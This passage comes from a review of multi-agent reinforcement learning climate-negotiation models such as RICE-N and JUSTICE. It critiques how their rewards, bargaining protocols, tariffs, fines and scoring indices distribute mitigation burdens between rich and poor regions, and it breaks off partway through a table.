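When Zhang and colleagues opened RICE-N to a competition, they required agents to pursue their "personal discounted long term reward". This design implies a division of the burden before any negotiation starts, because a region mitigates more if it suffers more from climate change, whatever its income or past emissions. If each unit of mitigation saved South 36 instead of 18 in the example, South would mitigate at 0.90 on its own and North would stay at 0.15.

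The regions in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* can differ far more than this. In a version with ten agents, a region that produces 14% of emissions has a damage coefficient of 1,000, while one that produces 10% has a coefficient of 1. The values are deliberately stylised and are not estimates for real countries. After training, some agents cut methane almost as far as the model allowed, and others made moderate cuts in energy emissions. Adaptation stayed close to zero.

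Lassen and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training, which they note often takes about 10 million steps when several agents learn together. They trained a neural network to imitate the climate model CICERO-SCM, which made each training step more than 100 times faster.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report that agents in this environment invest too little in mitigation compared with a simple coordinated benchmark. In their own extension, the agents can make promises to each other. When breaking a promise costs nothing, the four identical agents still do worse than they would with equal effort:

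| Climate damage | Total score with equal effort | Total score after learning (three runs) | Peak warming with equal effort | Peak warming after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −49.60 | −50.15 to −50.12 | 1.51 °C | 1.57 °C |
| Medium | −87.12 | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.51 °C | 1.54 to 1.56 °C |
| High | −190.83 | −210.33 to −206.01 | 1.44 °C | 1.49 to 1.53 °C |

The shortfall is about 1% of the total at low damage and 8% to 10% at high damage. At medium and high damage, every agent in every run, including those that did the least, also scored worse than it would have with equal effort.

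Equal effort is not the best possible outcome either, because agents facing a small fine for breaking promises reached totals of up to −85.10 at medium damage. The shortfall from full cooperation is therefore larger than the table shows.

It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from free-riding. Selfish agents can all lose by free-riding on each other, which could explain the poor scores. But the identical agents made very unequal efforts, which suggests that they also failed to learn well.

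### Similar and opposing goals

*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) tests what happens when agents are rewarded for different things. Its model has only three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each year, an agent can do nothing, halve its economic growth rate, make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

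The model tends towards one of two outcomes. In the good one, excess carbon falls to zero while output and renewable knowledge grow without limit. In the bad one, the economy stagnates and depends entirely on fossil fuels. Rudd-Jones and colleagues used three rewards:

- The "planetary boundary" reward increases with the agent's distance from three limits: too much carbon, too little output and no renewable knowledge. It drops to zero if the agent crosses one of them.
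- The output reward depends only on how far output is above its minimum.
- The carbon reward is higher the more carbon is in the atmosphere. Rudd-Jones and colleagues call this case slightly unrealistic and included it to test extreme opposition.

When all agents had the planetary boundary reward, they reached the good outcome in about 90% of runs, even with six or eight agents. Starting points mattered little once training was long enough. When one of two agents had the output reward instead, the success rate fell to 7%. An agent with the carbon reward cancelled out whatever the other agent did for the climate.

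The 90% figure comes from agents with separate rewards, so it isn't evidence for a team reward. Each agent applied the same formula to its own output and renewable knowledge, along with the shared level of carbon. Their interests were therefore similar but not identical.

This difference mattered when climate change hurt one agent less than the other. The less vulnerable agent collected more reward, and the two reached the good outcome less often. When its damage was a quarter of the normal level, it behaved much like an agent with the output reward, although its reward formula hadn't changed. Rudd-Jones and colleagues think the agent received too little information about how carbon affects output. It also had less to lose, which a true team reward would have offset by including the other agent's losses.

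The fall from 90% to 7% probably overstates how fragile cooperation is. The planetary boundary reward leads agents towards the outcome that counts as success, while the output reward does so only indirectly. The model also has only two long-run outcomes, so a modest change in behaviour can turn a success into a failure.

The success rate also does not measure fairness. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add up the agents' output before checking whether a run has succeeded, so a run can count as a success even if one agent has nearly all the output.

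### JUSTICE

Biswas and colleagues gave all 12 agents in JUSTICE the same reward, which has two parts, 1 divided by global warming in degrees and the sum of all regions' net output. Each year from 2015 to 2300, an agent observes its own region's damage, costs, output and emissions, as well as the temperature and the mitigation rates that all agents chose the year before. It then sets its own mitigation and savings rates. Population and technology follow a standard scenario in which current trends continue.

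The learning algorithm needs a single number to maximise, so Biswas and colleagues put both parts of the reward on a common scale, multiplied each by a weight and added them. They trained agents for 100 different weightings and repeated this with 10 random seeds (starting points for the computer's random numbers). They then discarded any policy if another did better on one part of the reward and at least as well on the other. The 22 remaining policies approximate the Pareto frontier between temperature and output.

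They examined three of these closely. The "economic policy" has the highest output and the most warming. The "climate policy" has the least warming, and its output starts low but catches up after 2150 because it avoids damage. The "compromise policy" lies between them. It did slightly better on both parts of the reward than the single solution from RICE50+, the 57-region planner model. All three policies cut emissions early, while mitigation in RICE50+ does not peak until around 2150.

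None of this required a utility function or welfare weights, but the reward still contains several value judgements.

Summing output counts a dollar the same in every region. Suppose the three plans from the previous section all led to the same warming. Plan A has the highest total, so JUSTICE would discard plans B and C, although both are better for South. Neither would appear on the frontier, whatever weighting a policymaker preferred.

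The sum also favours cutting emissions wherever that costs the fewest dollars, which implies a single carbon price, as Negishi weights do. JUSTICE has no transfers between regions, so a poor region with cheap cuts has to pay for them itself.

The temperature part gives less and less value to preventing further warming as the planet gets hotter. Going from 1 to 2 °C lowers it by 0.50, but going from 3 to 4 °C lowers it by only 0.08. Climate damage usually works the other way round, with each degree worse than the one before. The output part includes that damage, but only in dollars. (Rawat describes the temperature part as negative temperature, which would count every degree equally, but the formula is an inverse.)

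Rewarding output instead of consumption creates another problem if the agents choose their savings rates. Saving more raises later output with no penalty for the lost consumption, so an agent could gain by investing everything and leaving its people nothing to consume. The paper's main text lists the savings rate as a choice with values up to 100%, but according to an appendix, it follows historical data. If the agents do choose it, comparing JUSTICE with RICE50+ on output unfairly favours JUSTICE, because RICE50+ maximises welfare from consumption.

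### Is the compromise policy fairer?

Biswas and colleagues measured equity with the Gini index of emissions across the 12 regions. The compromise policy had the lowest average index, below the economic and climate policies. In RICE50+, the index started at a similar level but rose to about 0.5 by 2100. They conclude that the compromise policy distributes emissions more equitably and that the choice of objectives affects which regions bear the burden.

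The second conclusion is plausible. The first depends on what a Gini index of emissions can measure, and it has at least three weaknesses.

The Gini index treats every region as one unit, whatever its population. Suppose North has 400 million people, South has 1.6 billion, and each region emits 4 billion tonnes a year. The index is 0, which means perfect equality, although a Northerner emits 10 tonnes and a Southerner 2.5. If everybody emitted 4 tonnes, which many people would call fairer, South's total would be four times North's and the index would worsen to 0.3.

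Equal emissions also don't mean equal burdens. A region may emit little because it has paid for deep cuts or because it is poor, and the index can't distinguish the two. It also leaves out abatement costs, climate damage and income. If North stopped emitting while South continued, the index would be 0.5, the highest it can reach with two regions. Yet Lang's utilitarian planner does something similar when it lets the poorest regions emit more and has the richest cut most. The index's rise in RICE50+ could reflect unfairness or rich regions phasing out emissions first, and one would need the regional figures to tell which.

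The index also does not measure total emissions, so it stays the same if every region doubles its emissions. Under the compromise policy, emissions are more equal, but warming passes 2 °C and reaches about 3.5 °C by 2300, which does the most harm to vulnerable regions and later generations.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that the index is high under the climate policy because developing countries may have to limit emissions despite their need to grow. They think rich countries with high emissions probably emit even more under the economic policy. Both explanations make sense, but they are untested interpretations.

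The comparison with RICE50+ doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also differ in their climate equations, optimisation method and number of regions (Biswas and colleagues combined the 57 regions of RICE50+ into 12 for the comparison). Any of these differences could have affected the index.

The reward had no equity objective, so the low index was only a by-product of pursuing temperature and output goals. Under a different scenario or climate model, the index could rise without lowering any agent's reward. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that fair policy design needs smaller regions and separate equity objectives based on outputs such as regional damage and abatement costs.

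A reward vector could include such objectives, or even each region's welfare, as in the game with South and North. But the number of weightings grows quickly as objectives are added. With two objectives, 100 weightings cover the possibilities closely. Dividing the weight among 12 regions in steps of one-tenth gives 352,716 combinations, and each would need its own training run. Biswas and colleagues suggest choosing the weightings adaptively, which would reduce the number needed.

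The JUSTICE paper also acknowledges that real countries are likely to put their own interests first. It uses a team reward and a weighted sum partly because the researchers knew of no other algorithm that suited their problem. This is a reasonable start, but it makes JUSTICE a study of what a united world could do. The paper's claim that the framework "emulates real-world negotiations" goes too far, since no agent can make or refuse an offer.

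### Did the agents learn what the reward implies?

Training only approximates the behaviour that a reward implies. When researchers say training converged, they usually mean that the agents' policies or scores stopped changing much. Rawat points out, for economic models in general, that this doesn't prove the agents have reached an equilibrium.

Even the evidence that the scores settled can be weak. For JUSTICE, Biswas and colleagues show that the hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible outcomes the policies cover, levels off. As long as the algorithm keeps its best policies, the hypervolume can only rise or stay the same, so it would level off even if individual agents were still learning badly. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the million training steps were for each weighting or were split among all 100. If they were split, each set of agents learned from only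 about 35 simulated runs. Rudd-Jones and colleagues, using a different algorithm, needed 300 million steps or more to get consistent results from six or eight agents in a much simpler model.

One reason the agents converge slowly or not at all is that they all learn at the same time. By the time one agent has adapted to the others' behaviour, that behaviour has changed. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 3)*, compare this to "chasing a moving target". For example, a region that starts to make generous offers benefits only once the others have learned to accept them, and by then it may have learned that generosity brings no benefit.

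They also object that RICE-N's agents choose from a fixed list of mitigation rates. The algorithm supplied with RICE-N treats 30% and 40% as unrelated options, so it can't move smoothly between them as older optimisation methods can. For both reasons, they doubt that the algorithm reliably finds efficient equilibria.

Some evidence for this doubt came from the game with two identical regions, where anyone can calculate the right answer. Heitzig and colleagues found that agents who negotiated in this kind of game using the supplied algorithm did significantly better than agents who didn't negotiate. But the agents didn't reach a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players could gain by changing its behaviour together, and they sometimes mitigated more than was optimal for the group. Because the algorithm missed the right answer in such a simple game, its results for 27 unequal regions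 over a century deserve some suspicion.

### Several equilibria

A game can also have more than one equilibrium, so the reward alone may not determine the outcome. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC - Track 3: Consumption and the Challenges of Multi-Agent RL*, showed this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect:

- If both cooperate, each gets 4.
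- If both defect, each gets 1.
- If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In a single round, defecting is always better for the individual. If the game continues indefinitely, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever, and each values the next round at δ times the current one. Cooperating forever is worth 4/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because the player gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 0.25 or more, so the players don't need to be very patient.

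Jiralerspong and Gidel used the same type of algorithm as in RICE-N to train an agent that could observe only the previous round. When its partner always copied the agent's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat, the agent learned to cooperate regardless of what had happened before. It quickly learned to always defect when it trained against a copy of itself.

The payoffs were the same both times, but the agent ended up with 4 per round in one case and 1 in the other because what it learned depended on its training partner. Unconditional cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, since a selfish partner could have exploited it.

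This makes tests of negotiation rules hard to interpret. If the agents fail to cooperate, the rule may be bad, or it may allow a cooperative equilibrium that they didn't find. If they do cooperate, they may not have discovered how to exploit each other. Jiralerspong and Gidel add that human negotiators might not reach an equilibrium either, so it is unclear how much a simulation should require one.

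### A known last step

Most climate simulations end in a fixed year. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fixed end eliminates the cooperative equilibrium. Nobody can punish a player after the last round, so both players defect in that round. Their behaviour in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect in both. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Learning agents may not reason this far ahead, and mitigation differs from the prisoner's dilemma because a region gains something from its own cuts. Still, a known end weakens any cooperation that relies on future punishment. Lassen and colleagues add 15 years of later damage to the final reward, but this doesn't solve the problem because the agents can't respond to each other in those years. Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest ending each run at a random time. A constant 90% chance of another round has the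 same effect as setting δ to 0.9.

A random end can create its own problems, as can any end the agents can influence. In the simulations by Rudd-Jones and colleagues, a run ends when the agents reach the good outcome. Without discounting, some agents with the planetary boundary reward could earn more by delaying that outcome and collecting reward for longer. Discounting later rewards removed this incentive.

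With a team reward, agents have no reason to defect near the end, but their errors can still determine which region bears the burden. In the game with unequal regions, the team reward is highest when South mitigates at 0.9 and North at 0.3. If each rate is off by 0.1, the size of one step in JUSTICE, South might mitigate at 0.8 and North at 0.4. The team reward falls by only 0.5%, from 149.6 to 148.8, a difference agents could easily miss in noisy training. But South's score rises from 69.4 to 72.8, so it gains from cooperation instead of losing. A team reward therefore gives agents little reason to correct an error that matters a great deal to one region.

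For separate rewards, Jiralerspong and Gidel propose checking whether an outcome is an equilibrium by freezing all the trained agents except one and training a replacement for it. If the replacement gets a much higher reward, the outcome wasn't an equilibrium. Groups of regions could also gain by defecting together, but 27 regions can form more than 134 million groups, so researchers would have to test a random sample.

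Researchers could run a similar check on JUSTICE by freezing 11 agents and training the twelfth only on its own region's consumption, then repeating this for every region. The gains would show which regions have the strongest reason to leave the compromise policy, and so how much conflict the team reward leaves out.

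## How bargaining rules and sanctions distribute the burden

A designer can also leave the agents selfish and change the bargaining rules. These rules determine what a region can promise, whether it can break the promise, and what it loses by refusing to sign. The same rule can burden a poor region much more than a rich one, even though the rules usually apply to every region alike.

### The protocols in RICE-N

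A negotiation protocol is the set of rules by which agents propose, accept and enforce agreements. In RICE-N, Zhang and colleagues compared two protocols with a baseline in which each region makes its own choices without negotiating.

The first protocol is Bilateral Negotiation:

1. Each region sends every other region an offer with two numbers, the mitigation rate it promises and the rate it wants in return.
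2. Each region accepts or rejects every offer it receives.
3. Each region commits to the highest mitigation rate in any of its accepted deals.
4. An action mask, a restriction in the software that removes choices an agreement forbids, deletes all lower mitigation rates from the region's options for that five-year step.

The other is the Basic Club, which Renting and colleagues designed for the competition built around RICE-N. They combined the European Union's carbon border tariff with the climate club, a group of regions that commit to a minimum mitigation rate and put tariffs on regions that do less. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed such clubs as a way to overcome free-riding, and described his version as an idealised blueprint that would never exist in pure form. The Basic Club works as follows:

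1. Each region proposes a mitigation level from 0 to 9, where 9 means cutting 90% of emissions.
2. Regions accept or reject the proposals and commit to the highest level they accepted. Those at the same level form a club.
3. A club must charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions at lower levels. The minimum is 10 minus the exporter's level, so a region at level 7 faces a tariff of at least 3 from a club at level 9.
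4. For exporters at the club's own level or higher, the same formula sets a maximum. A club at level 6 can charge a region at level 8 at most 2.

In the simulations, warming over a century was 4.43 °C without a protocol and 2.09 °C with the Basic Club. When regions could go back on their commitments, it was 3.20 °C. Nearly half of the improvement therefore depended on making commitments binding.

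### High mitigation without learning

The masks have a stranger effect in Bilateral Negotiation, which Renting and colleagues found performed better after one episode of training than after extensive training. If the agents were learning to cooperate, we would expect more training to improve performance.

Untrained regions can end up making deep emissions cuts mostly because they exchange so many offers. With 27 regions, each one sends 26 offers and receives 26. Suppose untrained regions accept half of all offers at random, and the rates in the offers are spread evenly over the ten levels. Each of the 52 offers then has a 5% chance of binding the region to the top level, so the chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. The mask then forces the region to cut its emissions by 90%, although it has learned nothing about the climate or its own interests.

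Renting and colleagues entered three almost untrained versions of the protocol, and admitted that this was not in the spirit of the competition. They also objected that nobody can prevent a government from making a disagreeable choice. Other governments can only make that choice more costly, as tariffs do.

### Tariffs that didn't hurt their target

To test the tariffs, Renting and colleagues took agents trained without negotiation and picked one at random as the subject of each run. All other regions either charged the subject a fixed tariff of 5, 7 or 9, charged it nothing, or followed their trained behaviour. After 1,000 runs under each condition, the subject's reward did not differ significantly between conditions.

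They then fixed every region's actions at high levels of trade, where tariffs should matter most. A region's reward was the same whether the others charged it the maximum tariff or none. The regions that imposed the tariffs lost between 0.02% and 6.50% of their own reward.

This happened because of how the 2022 code handled trade. If North put a tariff on South's goods, the code reduced North's consumption. South still shipped the same quantity, so its consumption stayed the same. North couldn't punish South by refusing its goods either, since regions earned higher rewards without trade. Renting and colleagues conclude that states in the model "have no leverage with which to negotiate".

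This criticism also applies to their own Basic Club. If a tariff cost its target nothing, fear of tariffs can't explain why warming fell to 2.09 °C. The more likely cause is the rule that binds each region to the highest level it accepted. They acknowledge that researchers must fix the tariffs before testing whether such a club would survive losing a major member. One fix they suggest is to charge the exporter for goods it produces that go unconsumed because of the tariff.

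### What the 2025 version changed

The 2022 version of RICE-N did not include the Basic Club. Two of the critics, Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar, later joined the RICE-N team, and the 2025 paper makes their club one of its two main protocols. Rawat describes the club's tariff as proportional to the gap between a non-member's mitigation rate and the club's. A region just below the club's minimum therefore faces a lower tariff than under the original formula, which used the gap between each exporter's rate and the maximum possible rate.

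Under the bilateral rule, a region still commits to the highest rate among its accepted deals, which is what caused the trouble with masks. Rawat also reports that a club enforced by border tariffs sustained itself in the configurations tested. This would be an important result if the tariffs now reduce the target's reward. If they don't, something other than the sanctions holds the club together. Repeating the test with one heavily taxed region would show whether the tariffs reduce its reward.

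### What "more equitable" measures

Zhang and colleagues credit both protocols with "a more equitable distribution of the emission reduction costs". According to Rawat, abatement costs and mitigation rates were less unequal across regions with either protocol than without negotiation.

A less unequal outcome is not necessarily fairer. Suppose South emits three times as much carbon per dollar of output as North, so the same mitigation rate costs South three times as large a share of its output. Suppose also that costs rise with the square of the mitigation rate. The table compares four invented outcomes, using the Gini index to measure inequality.

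| Outcome | Mitigation rate, North / South | Abatement cost as a share of output, North / South | Gini index of mitigation rates | Gini index of cost shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% / 2% | 0.03% / 0.003% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Same minimum for both | 60% / 60% | 1% / 3% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equal cost shares | 60% / 35% | 1% / 1% | 0.13 | 0 |
| Only North mitigates | 60% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

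Moving from no agreement to a common minimum improves both indexes, even though South's burden rises from almost nothing to three times North's. The last outcome gets the worst possible score on both indexes, but someone who would divide the burden by past emissions or ability to pay might prefer it.

Which region bears the larger burden also depends on the unit. If North produces 50,000 dollars per person and South 5,000, the common minimum costs 500 dollars per person in North and 150 in South. North therefore bears the larger burden in dollars, but South gives up a larger share of its output, 3 percent compared with 1 percent.

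A protocol can also equalise mitigation rates without any fair bargaining. In the example where offers are random and regions accept them by coin toss, 93% of regions must mitigate at 90% and nearly all the others at 80%. The Gini index of their mitigation rates would be below 0.01, which is almost perfect equality. The 2025 agents had some training, but the rule still pushes regions towards the highest mitigation rates.

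### One minimum rate for rich and poor

Renting and colleagues used 40 runs to examine which regions bore the abatement costs in the version of their club that allows defection. Costs closely tracked the carbon intensity of a region's economy, with a correlation of 0.94, which accounts for 88% of the variation. They also tended to be higher in regions with less advanced technology (−0.40) and, more weakly, in those with less capital (−0.26) or lower output (−0.25).

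The weak correlations with capital and output mean that the club did not burden regions simply for being poor. But it gave poor regions no relief, and a region with old, carbon-intensive industry carried a heavy burden regardless of its wealth. This is hard to reconcile with the climate convention's principle of differentiated responsibilities.

Tariffs can add to this burden. Rawat notes that Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless those regions receive money or technology in return. The tariff puts the most pressure on regions that depend on exports to the club, which may not be the ones that emit the most or can best afford to stop.

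A single minimum still has advantages. One number is easier to negotiate than 27, and a uniform tariff on all goods spares officials from working out the carbon content of each product. Exempting poor regions could also attract polluting industry to them. Renting and colleagues therefore keep the common tariff and propose spending the revenue on green infrastructure and technology in the poorest countries. No region could do this in their version of RICE-N, because the code calculated tariff revenue but did not use it.

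Iverson (2024) proposes lower requirements for some countries instead. In this two-tier club, second-tier members avoid tariffs if their carbon price reaches a set fraction of the first tier's average. First-tier members have a reason to raise their own price, since doing so automatically raises the second tier's. In Iverson's calibration, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union. World abatement is four and a half times what countries would do without coordination, but only a third of the efficient level.

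The lower price is a concession to the second tier, but its members have no say in the fraction unless the first tier gives them one. Bourany's finding that the best carbon tax depends on the available means of redistribution seems relevant to clubs too. A club that can't pay poor countries may have to choose between a low minimum price that they would accept and a high one that keeps them out.

### Fines for broken promises

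As Renting and colleagues asked, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues let agents break any promise but may penalize them for it. In each simulated year, the agents first exchange offers, each with a promised and a requested effort of 0, 0.5 or 1. They then accept or reject these offers, and finally choose their actual climate measures. An agent receives a fixed fine if its effort is below the highest level it accepted. The offers cover only methane, so agents remain free to choose their energy and land use measures.

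These results are for four identical agents at medium climate damage, with three training runs for each size of fine. The scores exclude the fines.

| Fine | Total score | Score of the worst-off agent in any run | Share of mitigation per agent | Highest average effort an agent accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | −23.00 | 13% to 46% | not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | −21.56 | 19% to 33% | 0.68 |
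| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | −21.92 | 18% to 30% | 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | −23.72 | 17% to 33% | 0.32 |

Even a low fine made a large difference, raising the total above the −87.12 that the agents would get from equal effort. The agents still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments under the low fine, but a medium fine ended the violations. With a high fine, the agents promised little and so kept their promises, and in at least one run an agent accepted no offers.

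The trade-off that Moll-Elsborg and colleagues see between enforcement and ambition is plausible, but their figures support a fall in promised effort more clearly than any fall in actual mitigation. Peak warming was 1.47 to 1.48 °C with a high fine, almost the same as with a medium one, so the lower total probably came from how the agents spent money on mitigation and prevention, not from extra warming. The best high-fine run was also nearly as good as the medium-fine runs, and three runs are too few to tell how often the bad result would occur.

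Fines also made the agents' shares of the burden more similar, but these agents were identical. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues designed them that way so that differences between countries would not obscure the strategic behaviour, which means the simulation cannot address what a rich region owes a poor one.

If the regions were unequal, the size of the fine would raise a question of fairness. With logarithmic utility, a fine of 100 dollars per person hurts ten times as much in South as in North. South might keep every promise to avoid the fine, while North might treat it as a modest fee for emitting. A fine proportional to income would avoid this disparity, but rich regions would have to agree to it.

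### Offers that depend on other offers

A country that promises to mitigate unconditionally encourages others to free-ride. Heitzig and colleagues propose that countries instead make binding offers that take effect only if others do enough. Each country states what it will do at different levels of effort by the others, and the mechanism selects the largest set of actions that satisfies everyone's conditions.

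In one of their examples, country A passes a law offering to cut 1 billion tonnes of carbon for every 2 billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D then each offer to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, which meets every condition, so all of them become binding without a treaty.

In theory, the strong equilibria of this mechanism are efficient, and no country does worse than it could by refusing to cooperate. That still leaves room for very different burdens. In the game with unequal regions from the previous section, mitigation is cheap in South and expensive in North. If the outcome without an agreement is the fallback, the efficient deals that both would accept range between these two:

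- South mitigates at 84% and North at 32%. South gains nothing, and North's score rises from 73.45 to 78.76.
- South mitigates at 70% and North at 42%. North gains nothing, and South's score rises from 70.75 to 74.43.

Heitzig and colleagues accept that the result may be more or less equitable. Every country must benefit, a requirement they call a pragmatic limit on how much justice free negotiation can achieve. Within that limit, they suggest that countries that move first tie their offers to a measure of world effort that accounts for historical responsibility. A country with a quick legislature could set the terms for everyone else, while one that already mitigates unconditionally has less left to offer.

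There is little evidence yet on how learning agents would use the mechanism in a full climate model. Heitzig and colleagues tried it in RICE-N, but found the results mixed and chose not to rely on them. Their simulations also assumed that every country complies.

### What each region gets if the talks fail

The range of acceptable deals depends on what each region would get without a deal. A region that would do well without one can hold out for better terms, and this effect is strong in the same two-region game.

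Suppose the regions can now pay each other. They carry out the plan with the highest total score and divide the gain over their fallbacks equally, as the Nash bargaining solution requires when payments are possible. The rows of the table differ only in what happens if the regions fail to agree, except for the last row, where each missing unit of mitigation does twice as much damage in South. For simplicity, imposing a tariff does not lower North's score.

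| Situation | Fallback, South / North | Payment | Final score, South / North |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 70.75 / 73.45 | North pays 4.05 | 73.45 / 76.15 |
| A tariff would cost South 3 | 67.75 / 73.45 | North pays 2.55 | 71.95 / 77.65 |
| A tariff would cost South 6 | 64.75 / 73.45 | North pays 1.05 | 70.45 / 79.15 |
| South suffers twice the damage | 49.60 / 81.55 | South pays 7.10 | 53.10 / 85.05 |

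In the first three rows, both regions mitigate as much as before, so a study that looked only at emissions would find no difference. The threat of a tariff reduces what North has to pay. If the tariff would cost South 6, South signs an agreement that leaves it with 70.45, less than the 70.75 it would have with neither an agreement nor a tariff. North never has to charge the tariff, so records of tariffs paid would not show this harm. If North refused to pay anything, a threat costing South slightly more than 1.35 would make South accept the plan.

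The outcome in the last row is even harsher, because South pays North to mitigate more. South has more to lose from warming, so it would mitigate a great deal even without an agreement, and North can count on that. Dividing the gains equally sounds fair, but combined with self-interest it leads directly to this result, which most people would find perverse, particularly if North caused most of the damage.

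This also makes it harder to infer fairness from RICE-N's results. Each region's fallback is the baseline without negotiation, which includes the region's starting wealth, damage and mitigation costs. A bargaining procedure can give every region the same rights and still produce an agreement that favours the region that least needs one.

### Paying others to cooperate

Most of the learning simulations leave out transfer payments, although governments have argued about them at nearly every recent climate conference. Unlike a tariff, a payment can leave both sides better off. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, worked out how such payments affect the size of a club.

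In their model, N identical countries each choose an amount of abatement, q. Every country benefits from the total, and each pays a cost that rises with the square of its own q. With both parameters set to 1, a country's payoff is

payoff = total abatement − q²/2

A country outside the club sets its abatement, q, at 1, the point where a little more would cost it as much as it gained. Members of a club of K countries count the benefit to all members, so each sets q at K. With ten countries, a club of four yields 4 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 22 units of abatement, and each member gets 22 − 8 = 14 after subtracting its abatement cost. A member that leaves gets 15.5, because it saves most of its costs and the remaining three still abate. The club therefore shrinks to three, the largest stable size without transfers, regardless of the total number of countries.

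Now suppose the club can pay outsiders to abate, but only if it has at least five members. It wants each outsider to abate 6 units instead of 1. The extra abatement costs the outsider 17.5 and brings it a benefit of 5, so the club must pay it at least 12.5. If a member left a club of five, the payments would end and that member's payoff would fall from 30 to 21.5, so it stays. The following figures for ten countries come from Dutta and Mateen's formulas, assuming that the club pays only the minimum.

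| Arrangement | Club size | Total abatement | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 0 | 10 | none | 9.5 |
| Club without transfers | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Club pays outsiders | 5 | 55 | 30 | 49.5 |
| Any country can pay any other | 10 | 100 | 50 | none |

Every country gains from the payments, including those that make them. If any country can pay any other, there is an equilibrium in which all ten join and abatement is efficient. There may also be worse equilibria, in which each country waits for another to pay. Dutta and Mateen show that this problem disappears if countries announce their payments in turn.

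When abatement costs differed between countries, those with the highest costs were the most likely to join the club and pay the others. The paper suggests that these would be developed countries, which have higher labour costs. Payments would then flow from rich to poor. But who pays in the model depends on abatement costs, not on wealth or past emissions, so a poor country with unusually high costs would also have a reason to pay. The word "reparations" in the paper's subtitle describes a possible justification for the transfers, but the amounts depend on how much money is needed to buy more abatement.

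Simulations with data on real countries' emissions, incomes and vulnerability also suggest that payments can make clubs larger. In *Side payments*, one or two large emitters can start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of world emissions if mitigation's benefits are at least about three times its cost. Stable clubs are larger if new members help to pay, and somewhat smaller if equity requirements restrict who can be asked to contribute.

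### If every country has to agree

The Paris Agreement has no tariffs and almost every country belongs to it, so a club may be the wrong model. In *Ratcheting up Paris*, Llavador, Roemer and Stoerk (2025) ask where the agreement could lead if 154 countries kept negotiating until they were unanimous. The countries choose a limit on world emissions, and a single carbon price keeps emissions within it. Each government wants to maximize its carbon revenue minus its climate damage.

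Governments would normally want different emissions limits, but the model leads them to the same one by dividing permit revenue in proportion to climate damage. A country that suffers 10% of the damage from an extra tonne receives 10% of the revenue from selling the permit for it. At one limit, marginal revenue therefore equals marginal damage for every country, and none wants to change it.

In the calibrated model, this limit holds warming to 1.51 °C with a carbon price of 320 dollars per tonne of CO2. About 2.3 trillion dollars a year crosses borders, which is 0.8% of world output and around 20 times the climate finance goal under the Paris Agreement. Although no government in the model cares about inequality, the money flows on average from richer to poorer countries because warming hurts poorer countries more.

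The agreement limits warming to 1.51 °C, which is stricter than the 1.86 °C that is efficient in the same model. This is probably because governments value the permit revenue itself and, like a monopolist, gain from keeping permits scarce. The result therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the Paris target is economically ideal.

Greater damage entitles a country to more money in the unanimity model, but it had the opposite effect in the two-region bargain. There, South could only accept a deal or fall back on its own efforts, so greater damage weakened its position and it ended up paying North. The results differ because Llavador and colleagues assume that countries stay in the negotiations and accept the rule for dividing the revenue, so a rich country cannot improve its terms by threatening to leave. They find that the agreement breaks down if countries depart from this cooperative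 behaviour by more than a small amount.

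## How the scores used to judge a negotiation favour some outcomes

Agents in a simulated negotiation maximise their rewards, but the people who design the bargaining rules need a separate score to compare those rules. That score also contains value judgements. The competition built around RICE-N scored protocols only on warming and world output, so a protocol could win while making people poorer, and its score did not depend on who bore the cost.

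### Two indices and an area

Salesforce Research and the research institute Mila launched the competition, AI for Global Climate Cooperation, in 2022. It had three tracks (Zheng, Bethke and Rose, 2022). In the first, the organisers ranked protocols only by their climate and economic scores. In the second, a jury also considered each team's case for using its protocol in the real world. The third track was for critiques of the simulator.

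The climate index is higher when the planet warms less, and the economic index is higher when the world produces more. RICE-N's "gross output" is what remains after climate damage and abatement costs, so the economic index already deducts both.

One protocol may do better on climate and another on output, so the organisers measured the area under a team's Pareto frontier. Suppose a team enters one protocol with an economic index of 0.9 and a climate index of 0.5, and another with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The first covers a rectangle with an area of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second adds a strip above it of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, for a total of 0.63.

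Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2023) published the competition's results in *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings*. Below Sea Level, the team of Renting and colleagues, won the first track with a score of 0.9169, and the runner-up scored 0.7153. Heitzig and colleagues came last with 0.4751 but won the prize for critiques.

The proceedings also report that the best submission avoided 99% of the potential temperature increase and kept 90% of economic production. This probably refers to one of Below Sea Level's almost untrained protocols, since the team's Basic Club reduced warming by only about half.

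### Output that nobody consumes

Neither index measures consumption, although the agents' rewards depend on it. Jiralerspong and Gidel showed what follows from this with three runs, none of which involved negotiation:

| | Before training | After training | Almost no consumption |
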